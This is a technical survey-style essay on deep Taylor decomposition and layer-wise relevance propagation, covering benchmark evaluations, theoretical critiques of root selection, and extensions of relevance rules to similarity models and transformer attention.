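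The assessments also changed between two versions of the work. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020), the shorter version, covers seven methods. It lists low approximation error as the only principle that DeepLIFT and LRP-ε satisfy. In the 2021 table, DeepLIFT satisfies one more principle and LRP-ε satisfies none. The shorter paper mentions deep Taylor decomposition only once, as a first-order expansion at a well-chosen root, and does not criticise it.

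The abstract of the 2021 paper says that methods that follow more of the principles perform better on benchmarks, but the paper contains no benchmark results. Those are in the 2020 paper, which tested six methods but not deep Taylor decomposition. One test measured infidelity, a score explained below, on small networks trained on MNIST digits. The other used VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs in which the object's bounding box covered less than a third of the image. If the box contained n pixels, the score was the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lay inside it.

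In both tests, methods that satisfied more principles tended to do better. Six methods are too few to predict how well a seventh would do, and several of them are closely related. Expected Gradients, for example, is an average of integrated gradients.

The 2020 paper also shows that a second-order Taylor expansion only roughly approximates even a small network. The expansion missed the change in output by 8.4% on average for a three-layer fully connected network with sigmoid activations, and by 42% for a three-layer convolutional network. The principles hold exactly for the full series, but a computer can rarely calculate more than its first terms.

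### Infidelity and missing signs

The infidelity test is harder for a method that never gives negative relevance. In its simplest form, the test removes part of the input, adds up the removed features' relevances, and compares the total with the fall in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

The three-input neuron is again max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃) at (2, 2, 1). Setting one input at a time to zero gives these results:

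| Input removed | Fall in output | Relevance, z-rule | Squared error | Relevance, z⁺-rule | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The infidelity is ⅓ for the z-rule and 11/3 for the z⁺-rule, eleven times as high. Most of the difference comes from x₃, whose removal raises the output from 3 to 6. The z⁺-rule cannot predict this increase because it cannot assign negative relevance.

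The penalty disappears if no input lowers the output. Without its third input, the same neuron outputs 6, both rules return (4, 2), and both have zero infidelity. Deep Taylor decomposition should therefore do worst on data such as the concrete samples that Samek and colleagues analysed, where some properties lower the predicted strength. Photographs of a single object may contain less evidence against the class.

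Another common way to score a heatmap is to correlate it with the true contributions. The z⁺-rule's relevances lack signs, yet the rule can score worse on this measure when the evaluator ignores signs than when they are included. For example, if the true contributions relative to zero are (4, 2, −3) and the z⁺-rule's relevances are (2, 1, 0), the correlation is 0.97, because the rule keeps the order of the inputs and correlation ignores scale. If the evaluator first takes the absolute values of the true contributions, (4, 2, 3), the correlation drops to 0.5, because the third input is now the second most important but the z⁺-rule still ranks it last.

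A very low score for deep Taylor decomposition is a bad result only on metrics where higher is better, such as AUROC and precision. Lower is better for infidelity and for deletion tests that report the area under the falling class score. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, taking second-order terms into account improved the average infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, and from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU.

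### Locating the right object

Deep Taylor decomposition scores better on tests of whether the relevance falls on the right object. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet test, using the z⁺-rule in every layer scored higher than LRP-0, but most of the photographs show only one main object.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which Arras and colleagues published in 2022, is harder in this respect. The network answers a question, such as what colour one object is, about a computer-generated picture of several simple objects. The benchmark measures how much of the relevance falls on the objects that the question concerns. The z⁺-rule located them well. This seems to contradict the finding that the rule's heatmaps are class-insensitive, since highlighting every object would not have been enough.

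Sixt and Landgraf replicated the experiment and also computed the heatmap for a wrong answer to the same question, and the heatmap did not change. Both results can be true because the network takes both the picture and the question as input. The question affects the activations, which determine how the z⁺-rule divides relevance in each layer, so a different question can move the relevance to a different object. Choosing a different answer to the same question changes only the neuron where the backward pass starts, and in a deep network the z⁺-rule loses nearly all information about where it started.

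On this reading, the heatmap can show which object the network used, but not why it answered "red" rather than "blue". The z⁺-rule is therefore reasonable for checking that a network uses the right object, but not for investigating a wrong answer. A benchmark that explains only correct answers does not distinguish between these uses, so it needs a second measurement in which the evaluator explains an incorrect answer and checks that the heatmap changes.

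### Disagreement between metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examines how much a method's rank depends on the choice of metric. Its benchmark covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, with data that include photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. Deep Taylor decomposition is not among the methods. The closest is LRP with a mixture of rules that depends on the network, including the z⁺-rule (labelled 0⁺ in the paper).

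For each combination of image data set and network, Klein and colleagues tested whether different metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. Among the metrics meant to measure whether a heatmap reflects the model's behaviour, agreement was significantly better than random in 44% of cases on average, with 100% for Expected Gradients and 22% for LRP. A researcher who tests LRP with one or two of these metrics can easily get a different rank than other metrics would give. The same probably applies to deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP.

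Expected Gradients also performed best overall. This fits Deng and colleagues' table, where it satisfies all three principles. But Grad-CAM satisfies them too, and its ranks varied considerably across metrics.

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) review 33 evaluations and also note that methods often pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. They conclude that faithfulness is too broad a goal, because every heatmap has to leave something out. They recommend that users first decide which properties matter for their task, such as sensitivity to the class or stability under small changes to the input (continuity), and then compare methods on those. Deep Taylor decomposition would score well on continuity and poorly on sensitivity to the class, and an average of the two would be of little use.

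### Software settings

Default settings can also lower a score. Boggust and colleagues describe using integrated gradients on X-ray images, where the usual reference value of zero represents black. If dark pixels mark a fracture, the method will treat them as unimportant. A radiologist they interviewed worried that a software vendor might leave such a setting unchanged, with serious consequences for patients.

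In deep Taylor decomposition, the equivalent settings are the rule for the first layer and the permitted range of the inputs. The wrong range can reverse the ranking of the inputs, as it did in the earlier zᴮ-rule example when the range grew from 0–4 to 0–10. The same could happen if someone normalises the images but keeps the old range.

Published comparisons use the name "deep Taylor" for several different procedures. Montavon and colleagues used the zᴮ- or w²-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule above it, and Gu and colleagues followed this procedure with the zᴮ-rule. In their shift test, Kindermans and colleagues used roots at zero, which is the z-rule. Deng and colleagues analysed a rule that keeps only positive products and doesn't treat the first layer separately. Wilming and colleagues used the default settings of iNNvestigate.

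These differences decide the outcome of some tests. The w²-rule passes the shift test but the z-rule fails it. The theorem about negative contributions affects the z⁺-rule with a reference of zero, but not the zᴮ-rule with its own corner as the reference. The suppressor test is an exception, because all the rules except PatternAttribution gave the suppressor half the credit on average in the two-input example. A score is reproducible only if the paper names the rule for each layer, the input range, and how biases and pooling were treated. Zennit users choose the rules themselves, so this information is at least in their code.

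## Whether Taylor's theorem justifies the rules, 2022 to 2026

Some later writers saw LRP's derivation from Taylor's theorem as a reason to trust it. In a 2022 overview, Holzinger and colleagues listed LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages and said it made the method "trustworthy and robust". Sixt and Landgraf published their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year, concluding that the rules do not meet the theorem's conditions and that the theory can justify virtually any heatmap.

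### The recursive expansion

Sixt and Landgraf analyse the method in its general form, before any relevance model simplifies it. The relevance of the explained output neuron is its activation. In each layer below, with activations a, neuron i has the relevance

Rᵢ(a) = Σⱼ ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ(ã⁽ʲ⁾(a)) · (aᵢ − ãᵢ⁽ʲ⁾(a)),

where j runs over the neurons above and Rⱼ is a function of a. The formula is the familiar expansion of one neuron at its own root, but the notation ã⁽ʲ⁾(a) makes explicit that the root may change when the activations change. The next expansion down has to differentiate Rᵢ, so it also has to differentiate the root.

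Applying this definition literally takes a lot of computation. Finding the derivative of Rⱼ at a root requires evaluating the relevance function there, which requires finding new roots in all the layers above. The training-free relevance model avoids this by treating each relevance as an activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf prove their main results for the full definition, so they do not depend on one particular rule or approximation.

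They also object that nothing uniquely determines this definition. Four axioms do so for the Shapley value, but Montavon and colleagues motivate the recursion mainly by analogy with divide-and-conquer algorithms, which split a hard problem into easier ones.

### Where a root may lie

Taylor's theorem guarantees an exact first-order expansion of a ReLU network only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf expect these regions to be tiny in deep networks, so a root such as a photograph with the building removed is unlikely to lie in the input's region.

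Expanding layer by layer cannot help with this, although it was meant to. Sixt and Landgraf prove by induction, starting at the output, that the region in which a layer's relevances keep their gradients is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer.

The proof concerns all the relevances of a layer together, but each neuron has its own root, and its expansion is exact as long as its relevance is linear between the input and that root. Take f = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2). At the input (3, 2), the w²-rule expands h₁ at (1.4, 2.8), where h₂ is inactive. This root is outside the network's linear region, because the slope of f in x₁ is 3 at the input and only 2 next to the root. The expansion of h₁ is still exact and assigns 3.2 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂.

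Sixt and Landgraf accept this for a network with one hidden layer, where they consider a point valid if the neuron is active there. Deeper networks allow less freedom because a neuron's relevance also depends on which neurons above it are active. The restriction still holds, but it is somewhat looser than the proposition suggests.

### Fixed roots

Sixt and Landgraf show that if the roots stay where they are when the input changes slightly, the whole recursion reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, apart from any relevance left at the root itself.

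The proof follows one quantity down through the layers. Assume that, near the current input, each relevance in some layer has the form

Rⱼ = cⱼaⱼ + constant, with cⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ.

This is true at the top, where the relevance is the output itself and cⱼ is 1. An active neuron's activation is Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, so the derivative of Rⱼ with respect to aᵢ is cⱼwᵢⱼ. Expanding at fixed roots gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼwᵢⱼ · (aᵢ − ãᵢ⁽ʲ⁾),

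with j running over the active neurons. As a function of aᵢ, this is a straight line with the slope Σⱼ cⱼwᵢⱼ, and by the chain rule that slope is ∂f/∂aᵢ. The assumption therefore holds for the next layer down as well, and so on to the inputs. If the neurons of the first layer all share the root x̃, the sum becomes

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

With x̃ = 0 this is gradient × input. The roots in the upper layers have dropped out completely.

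Sixt and Landgraf think fixed roots would be a sensible choice, since one could search for a root once per linear region and reuse it. The theory also allows the root to jump at the border between two regions. The method can therefore be equivalent to the gradient, although its inventors wanted it to be steadier.

The last step of the proof depends on the shared root, but deep Taylor decomposition normally gives every neuron its own. The earlier network f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) has the gradient (2, 0) at (3, 1). If the first neuron's root is fixed at (1, −1) and the second's at (2, 2), their relevances are (2, 2) and (1, 1), which add up to (3, 3). With a single root, the second input's relevance would always be zero, because the gradient's second entry is zero. When the roots are fixed separately, the upper layers still contribute only the ordinary gradient, but the first layer's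 rule can change the result.

### Roots that move with the input

Most published rules use roots that depend on the activations rather than fixed ones. The derivative of such a root enters the next expansion, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that a suitable derivative can produce any attribution.

A network with two layers is enough to see this. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

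At the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (4, 2) and the output is 2. Near this input, f equals 2x₂, so x₁ does not affect the output.

Any point (s, s) is a root of the output neuron. Expanding there gives h₁ the relevance h₁ − s and h₂ the relevance s − h₂, which always add up to the output. Now let the root follow the activations according to

s = h₂ + m · (h₁ − 2h₂),

where m is any number. At this input h₁ is exactly twice h₂, so s is 2 whatever the value of m. All these choices therefore have the same root, (2, 2), and the same hidden relevances, 2 and 0. They differ only in where the root would be for slightly different inputs.

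Written in terms of the inputs, the relevance of h₁ is

h₁ − s = m · x₁ + (2 − 3m) · x₂.

An expansion at a point just off the origin gives x₁ a relevance of 3m and x₂ a relevance of 2 − 3m. The hidden unit h₂ has zero relevance at this input, so it passes on almost none when the root is very close to the input.

| m | How the root moves | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s = h₂ | 0 | 2 |
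| ½ | s = ½h₁ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ⅔ | s = ⅔h₁ − ⅓h₂ | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | s = 4h₁ − 7h₂ | 12 | −10 |

Every row adds up to 2. Requiring positivity removes the last row but still allows any split of the credit, from all of it going to x₁ to all of it going to x₂.

The freedom comes from giving the two hidden neurons different roots. If both are expanded just off the origin, h₂ passes down (−3m, 3m) and the total is (0, 2) for every m. More generally, if the hidden relevances add up to the output at all nearby inputs and the first-layer neurons share a root, the result is again the gradient times the difference from that root, however the upper roots move. Deep Taylor decomposition is so permissive because it allows each neuron its own root, which is also what distinguishes it from the simple version.

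Two rows of the table correspond to something people have proposed. In the first, the root moves exactly as in the z⁺-rule, towards h₁ = h₂ with h₂ unchanged. Following that movement correctly attributes the whole output to x₂. The published method gives 1.5 and 0.5 instead, as in the second row, because the training-free model assumes that the relevance of h₁ stays at half its activation. In this example, at least, the z⁺-rule's misattribution comes from the relevance model, not the choice of root.

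### Negative biases and smooth activations

Montavon and colleagues required biases of zero or below so that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf respond with a layer whose biases are all −1. Its output and gradient are both zero at the origin. For example, the neuron max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3, but an expansion at x = 0 attributes 0 · 3 = 0 to the input. An expansion at x = 1 attributes the full output, 1 · (3 − 1) = 2, if it uses the slope from the active side.

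The counterexample is correct, and it weakens accounts that place the root of LRP-0 at zero, such as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). It weakens the justification for the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules much less, because they use a point with zero gradient only to set the search direction and expand at the boundary on the way.

A smooth activation function such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), has no linear regions. Its gradient never jumps, so the theorem allows a root anywhere, although a good approximation may need many higher-order terms. But softplus is never zero, so strictly speaking it has no root.

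Sixt and Landgraf point to a further difficulty, which arises from the recursion. Let F be a smooth function of one activation h, with the root h̃(h). The relevance is F′(h̃) · (h − h̃), and the next layer needs its derivative:

F′(h̃) · (1 − h̃′) + F″(h̃) · h̃′ · (h − h̃).

The second term contains a second derivative of F. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero within a linear region, but in a smooth network it remains and has to be differentiated again for each further layer. After n layers the formula contains derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how such long chains behave. The second term has h̃′ as a factor, so it disappears if the root is fixed. The proposition does not treat this case separately.

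Practitioners ignore the problem. According to Binder and colleagues, most LRP methods pass relevance backward through the activation function unchanged, even when it is smooth, and this works in practice for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. That may well be true, but it is an empirical finding with little support from Taylor's theorem.

### An untrained network with ten neurons per layer

Sixt and Landgraf also tested where the roots of the training-free method lie. Their network had ten inputs and three linear layers of ten neurons, each followed by a ReLU. The weights were random and the biases non-positive. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, computed the roots explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Points in the same linear region have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test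 can miss some roots that lie outside the input's region.

For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots passed. The theory requires 100%, and none of the four rules tested (LRP-0, LRP-γ, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule) reached it. A second check measured how often the network's output was exactly the same at the root as at the input, which should never happen if the root is to explain the output. For LRP-γ, it happened in 13.85% of cases.

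Sixt and Landgraf can legitimately use an untrained network for their stated purpose of refuting a general claim, because if the derivation guaranteed valid roots, it would guarantee them for random weights too. But the percentages cannot be applied to a trained image classifier. They expect larger networks to do worse because they have more linear regions. This is plausible, though exponential growth in the number of regions is a worst case. They did not locate the roots in any trained network, and their one experiment with such a network, the CLEVR-XAI replication, tested whether heatmaps change with the answer.

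There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. The test compares gradients of the network, so it can reject a root at which the individual neuron's expansion is exact, as in the example with h₂ switched off. The pseudocode also departs from the derivation, in which a neuron's root is the point where its activation has fallen to zero. It instead moves the root until the neuron's weighted sum has fallen by the neuron's relevance, which in the lower layers usually differs from its activation. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, h₁ had an activation of 4 and a relevance of 6. Its root should be where the sum reaches 0, but the pseudocode would go on to −2, where the neuron is off. Both roots give the same relevances, so comparing them with those from the software library Captum, which agreed to within 10⁻⁸, could not have revealed the difference.

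The pseudocode also leaves the root at the input when a neuron's relevance is zero. There is then nothing to explain, but the neuron would still count as a success in the first check and a failure in the second. Sixt and Landgraf do not say whether they excluded these cases.

The general claim still fails, because the training-free method has no step that keeps a root in the right region, and one misplaced root refutes a guarantee. The experiment doesn't show how much the misplacement matters, because its check counts a 1% change in the gradient as a failure, just as it does a reversal. Comparing the resulting relevances with those from the true relevance functions would be more informative.

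### A theory that permits everything and rules that do not

The theory permits any explanation, as the toy network illustrates, but it does not follow that the published rules are arbitrary. The z⁺-rule is a fixed formula with no adjustable settings, so it returns one heatmap for a given network and image. Researchers have tested such heatmaps and found that they change smoothly with the input and hardly at all with the class. Binder and colleagues also used deletion tests to tell good values of γ and β from bad ones, although the theory allows them all.

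The first statement does mean that the derivation is not evidence for a rule. If the same argument, with a slightly different root, would have supported the opposite attribution, then it gives no reason to believe either one, and the rule has to be justified by how it performs.

Some of the method's inventors may be close to this position. Alexander Binder, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, wrote with two colleagues in 2025 that the reasons for LRP's high faithfulness "remain insufficiently understood". Their analysis of the rules does not use roots. In 2019 Montavon and colleagues advised users to inspect the properties of their network's layers and to ask which kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf quote this advice as proof that the choice of rule is left to the user, though one can also read it as a modest description of engineering.

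On that reading, the expansion helps designers see which quantities a rule has to specify and what each choice implies, and designers then choose by experiment. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) presents the framework this way, with the designer deciding where to put the root and how to distribute the bias among the inputs.

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies the same procedure to support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples called support vectors. The relevance to be passed down is a product of three terms that all depend on the input in complicated ways. The method holds two of them constant and expands the remaining linear function to first order. The approximation is best when one pair of support vectors dominates.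 An adjustable setting η between 0 and 1, rather than Taylor's theorem, determines where each reference point lies on a line segment.

I think this limited defence holds, but accepting it means giving up the claim that Holzinger and colleagues made. A recipe can be very useful for producing candidates to test without making them trustworthy.

### Looking for better roots

Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory. They recommended methods with a simpler motivation, such as measuring how much of the input one can delete or cover with noise before the output changes. Sixt (2024) repeated in a doctoral dissertation that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or the same as gradient × input.

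Later that year, *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024), presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in Melbourne, accepted part of the criticism and tried to fix the method. It attributes the method's underperformance to the fact that roots can lie outside the region where the network is linear. It derives how an ideal root relates to the relevances being propagated, learns a general procedure for inferring roots by gradient descent, and constrains the final choice of root. The paper reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers.

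Better roots of this kind would answer the objection about linear regions but not, on their own, the one about permissiveness, because many roots can lie in the right region and still lead to different heatmaps. An optimiser picks one of these roots according to its objective, so the choice has to be justified by that objective because the theory does not justify it. If the learned roots vary with the activations, the next expansion should include their derivatives, as in the toy network.

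The objective could instead come from outside the network. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) repeats the warning that deep Taylor decomposition can yield almost any explanation, depending on the roots. It also notes that PatternAttribution's root, the estimated distractor, avoids the problem of suppressor variables in linear models. A model of how the data arose justifies that root, and Taylor's theorem does not provide such a model.

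## Use in transformers and other architectures, 2018 to 2026

### Anomalies

*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) extended deep Taylor decomposition beyond ReLU image classifiers to one-class support vector machines, which learn what normal data look like and flag inputs that differ. Such a model sums an input's weighted similarities to the support vectors uⱼ.

To explain an outlier, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon rewrote the model as a two-layer network. With a Gaussian similarity function of width σ and support-vector weights αⱼ, the layers compute

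hⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² / 2σ² − log αⱼ, o = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ).

The output o is a soft minimum of the distances hⱼ, so a point is an outlier only if it is far from every support vector. Subtracting o from every hⱼ gives a root. The Taylor expansion at this root is exact, because lowering all the distances by the same amount lowers the soft minimum by that amount and leaves its gradient unchanged. For distances of 2 and 3.1, the output is 1.71, and the nearer support vector gets a relevance of 1.28 and the other gets 0.43.

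Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon use integrated gradients for the last step, from distances to pixels. A first-order expansion at the support vector, the only point where the squared distance is zero, would attribute nothing because the gradient is also zero there. Integrated gradients divide the relevance among pixels in proportion to their squared differences from the support vector. If only two pixels differ, by 3 and 1, they get 90% and 10%.

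The method was tested on images with a digit of one class on the left and nothing on the right. When a second digit was added on the right, the method assigned relevance mainly to that side. When the left digit was also changed to another class, the method assigned relevance to both sides, whereas a Gaussian model with a separate variance for each pixel largely missed the change on the left.

### Similarity

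In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), Eberle, Büttner and colleagues explain why a network rates two images as similar. The similarity is a dot product of the network's outputs for the two images, y = Σₘ φₘ(x)φₘ(x′). A first-order expansion near the origin leaves the whole output in the remainder, as it did for x₁x₂. Eberle and colleagues therefore keep the second-order terms, each of which pairs a feature from one image with a feature from the other.

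For example, suppose φ(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and two images have features (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their similarity is 3 × 4 = 12. The first image's first feature contributes 2 when paired with the second image's first feature, and 6 when paired with its second feature. The first image's second feature contributes 1 and 3 in the same pairings. The four contributions add up to 12, and each belongs to a pair of features, one from each image.

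Their method, BiLRP, expands layer by layer. Its relevance model for two neurons is the product of their activations times a constant, and its root is a point where both activations have just reached zero. The method searches for this point in the same way as LRP-γ. In practice there is no need to track every pair of neurons, because the result equals

BiLRP(y) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′),

where ⊗ multiplies every relevance in one heatmap by every relevance in the other. The program computes one LRP heatmap per image for each output dimension and combines them at the end.

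With γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to multiplying second derivatives by the inputs, which is as noisy as gradient × input. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to copy a hand-written similarity function with a known correct explanation, and found that a nonzero γ worked better. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) later used BiLRP to examine representations learned without labels, and the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) mentions its use on text encoders.

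### Why attention breaks the rules

A transformer represents a text or image as a sequence of tokens, such as word parts or image patches, with a vector for each. Its attention layers let tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key, suitably scaled, gives a matching score z. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

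sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

and the output for the querying token is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ. One such unit is an attention head, and a layer has several of them.

The earlier rules assume fixed weights, but attention computes its weights from the input. For a product ab, gradient × input assigns the full ab to each factor, so the relevances add up to twice the output. Normalisation layers divide a token's vector by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector barely changes the output, and the relevances add up to almost zero. The softmax has no root because its outputs are always positive.

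*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) avoided much of this by using LRP to measure the relevance of whole attention heads, without continuing the propagation to the input tokens.

### Restoring the sum by rescaling

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, propagate relevance through the whole transformer. They cite deep Taylor decomposition for their general formula, which multiplies each input by a derivative and by the ratio of relevance to output. They do not name a root point. In linear layers, they keep only the positive products of input and weight.

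They prove that their formula conserves relevance when a layer adds two inputs but generally not when it multiplies them. Even with addition, skip connections can make the relevances grow extremely large. If a layer's input is 100 and its result is −99, their sum is 1, and an output relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. The relevances grow as this repeats over many layers.

Chefer and colleagues rescale the two totals so that they add up to the incoming relevance. In this example, the rescaled relevances are 0.503 and 0.497, which add up to 1. But a part that counted heavily against the output now counts for it, almost as much as the other part. No Taylor expansion justifies this division of the relevance.

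In each attention layer, Chefer and colleagues' method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive results, and averages them over the heads. It then combines the layers by matrix multiplication, so the final heatmap is not itself a propagated relevance. The gradient makes the heatmap depend on the class. Chefer and colleagues describe their approach as mechanistic and aim mainly at good benchmark results. In later work, they dropped the relevances and used only attention weights and gradients, which suggests that deep Taylor decomposition had contributed little to the method's success.

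### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where gradient × input loses conservation. In a normalisation layer, the share of the relevance that survives is

ε / (ε + Var[x]),

where Var[x] is the variance of the layer's inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth is left. In an attention head, the error depends on how the matching scores vary together with the token vectors.

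LRP can be applied to transformers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants. Both layers then become linear, so LRP-0 applies. A programmer only has to stop the gradient at these two places and compute gradient × input as usual.

Ali and colleagues treat attention weights as constants and call this a locally linear expansion, but they choose no root. For the product of attention weight and value, one can supply a root afterwards by setting the value to zero and leaving the weight unchanged. Expanding at this root attributes the whole product to the value, with no remainder. Queries and keys therefore get no relevance, so the heatmap cannot show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

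Ali and colleagues tested the rules on text by starting from a sentence of blank tokens and restoring the original tokens, most relevant first. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
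| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Constant standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation layers. Holding only the attention weights constant even lowered the score on IMDB.

### AttnLRP's softmax rule

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well, so they needed a rule for the softmax. They start from a first-order expansion of a layer's output fⱼ at a reference point x̃ and collect the terms as

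fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ Jⱼᵢxᵢ + b̃ⱼ,

where Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of fⱼ with respect to xᵢ at x̃. The "bias" b̃ⱼ contains everything else, including the approximation error. Input i then receives the fraction Jⱼᵢxᵢ / fⱼ(x) of the relevance of output j, and the bias absorbs the rest.

For the softmax they expand at the input itself, x̃ = x. The derivative of sⱼ with respect to zᵢ is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) if i = j and −sᵢsⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by zᵢ and dividing by sⱼ gives the fraction zᵢ(1 − sᵢ) or −zᵢsᵢ. Adding up what input i gets from all the outputs yields

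R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ)).

A matching score gets positive relevance if it is positive and its attention weight has more than its proportional share of the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues expand the layer at the input itself, which is not a root. The original definition would then assign zero relevance to every input, because xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is zero. They instead multiply the derivative by xᵢ and move the difference into the bias, which they note amounts to gradient × input for the layer. They also argue that a softmax should have a bias, because it outputs 1/N for each of its N inputs even when all of them are zero.

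### The equal split

For a product ab, a first-order Taylor expansion at the input assigns ab to each factor and leaves a bias of −ab. Splitting the bias equally between the factors, or omitting it and rescaling, gives each factor half the relevance. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero gives the same result.

The equal split comes from treating the remainder symmetrically, and Taylor's theorem does not require it. As with x₁x₂, expanding at the root (0, b) or (a, 0) would give everything to one factor. The equal split is reasonable when neither factor has priority, but crediting only the value, as Ali and colleagues do, also corresponds to an exact expansion.

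Now take two tokens with matching scores z = (1.10, 0) and values V = (4, 8). The softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5, and its relevance is also 5. The two products receive 3 and 2. Each product passes half to its value and half to its attention weight, so the weights have relevances of 1.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5. The softmax rule then gives

R(z₁) = 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, R(z₂) = 0 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.5) = 0.

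The first score has negative relevance because raising it moves weight from the value 8 to the value 4, which lowers the output.

| Method | V₁ | V₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Sum (output: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Constant attention weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

AttnLRP assigns 2.91 of the relevance, more than half of the total, to the softmax's bias. Its other entries are exactly half those of gradient × input, so up to this point the new rules change only the scale. The scale matters in a complete network because the skip connection around the attention layer does not halve the relevance it carries.

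Adding 1 to both matching scores would not change the attention weights or the output, but it would change the scores' relevances to −0.79 and 0.38. If the extra 1 comes from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, the difference in relevance goes to that bias, and the tokens' relevances stay the same.

Achtibat and colleagues also derive a rule for normalisation layers, this time expanding around an actual root, the origin. The rule passes relevance through the division by the standard deviation unchanged, as Ali and colleagues' rule does. But with ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at the origin is 1,000, so at a variance of 1 the linear term is about 1,000 times the actual output. The proof assigns the large remainder to the same input. Any slope would therefore have led to the same rule, so the expansion does not determine it.

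### AttnLRP's scores

The main test deletes tokens or pixels, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, and higher is better. For the question-answering model Mixtral 8x7b, the table shows how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in the text.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers |
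|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights and gradients (Chefer and colleagues' later method) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Constant attention weights, LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

On photographs, nearly all of the improvement over Ali and colleagues' method comes from using LRP-γ in the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. The new rules help more on language models. For LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia, using them in the attention layers raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and using the equal split in the feed-forward layers, which also multiply two input-dependent quantities, raised it to 10.93.

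Two other softmax rules, passing relevance through unchanged and distributing the softmax's bias equally among the inputs, produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ on LLaMA 2, compared with a range of about −4 to 4 for AttnLRP. These rules can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and propagating that relevance to the next layer down then requires dividing by zero.

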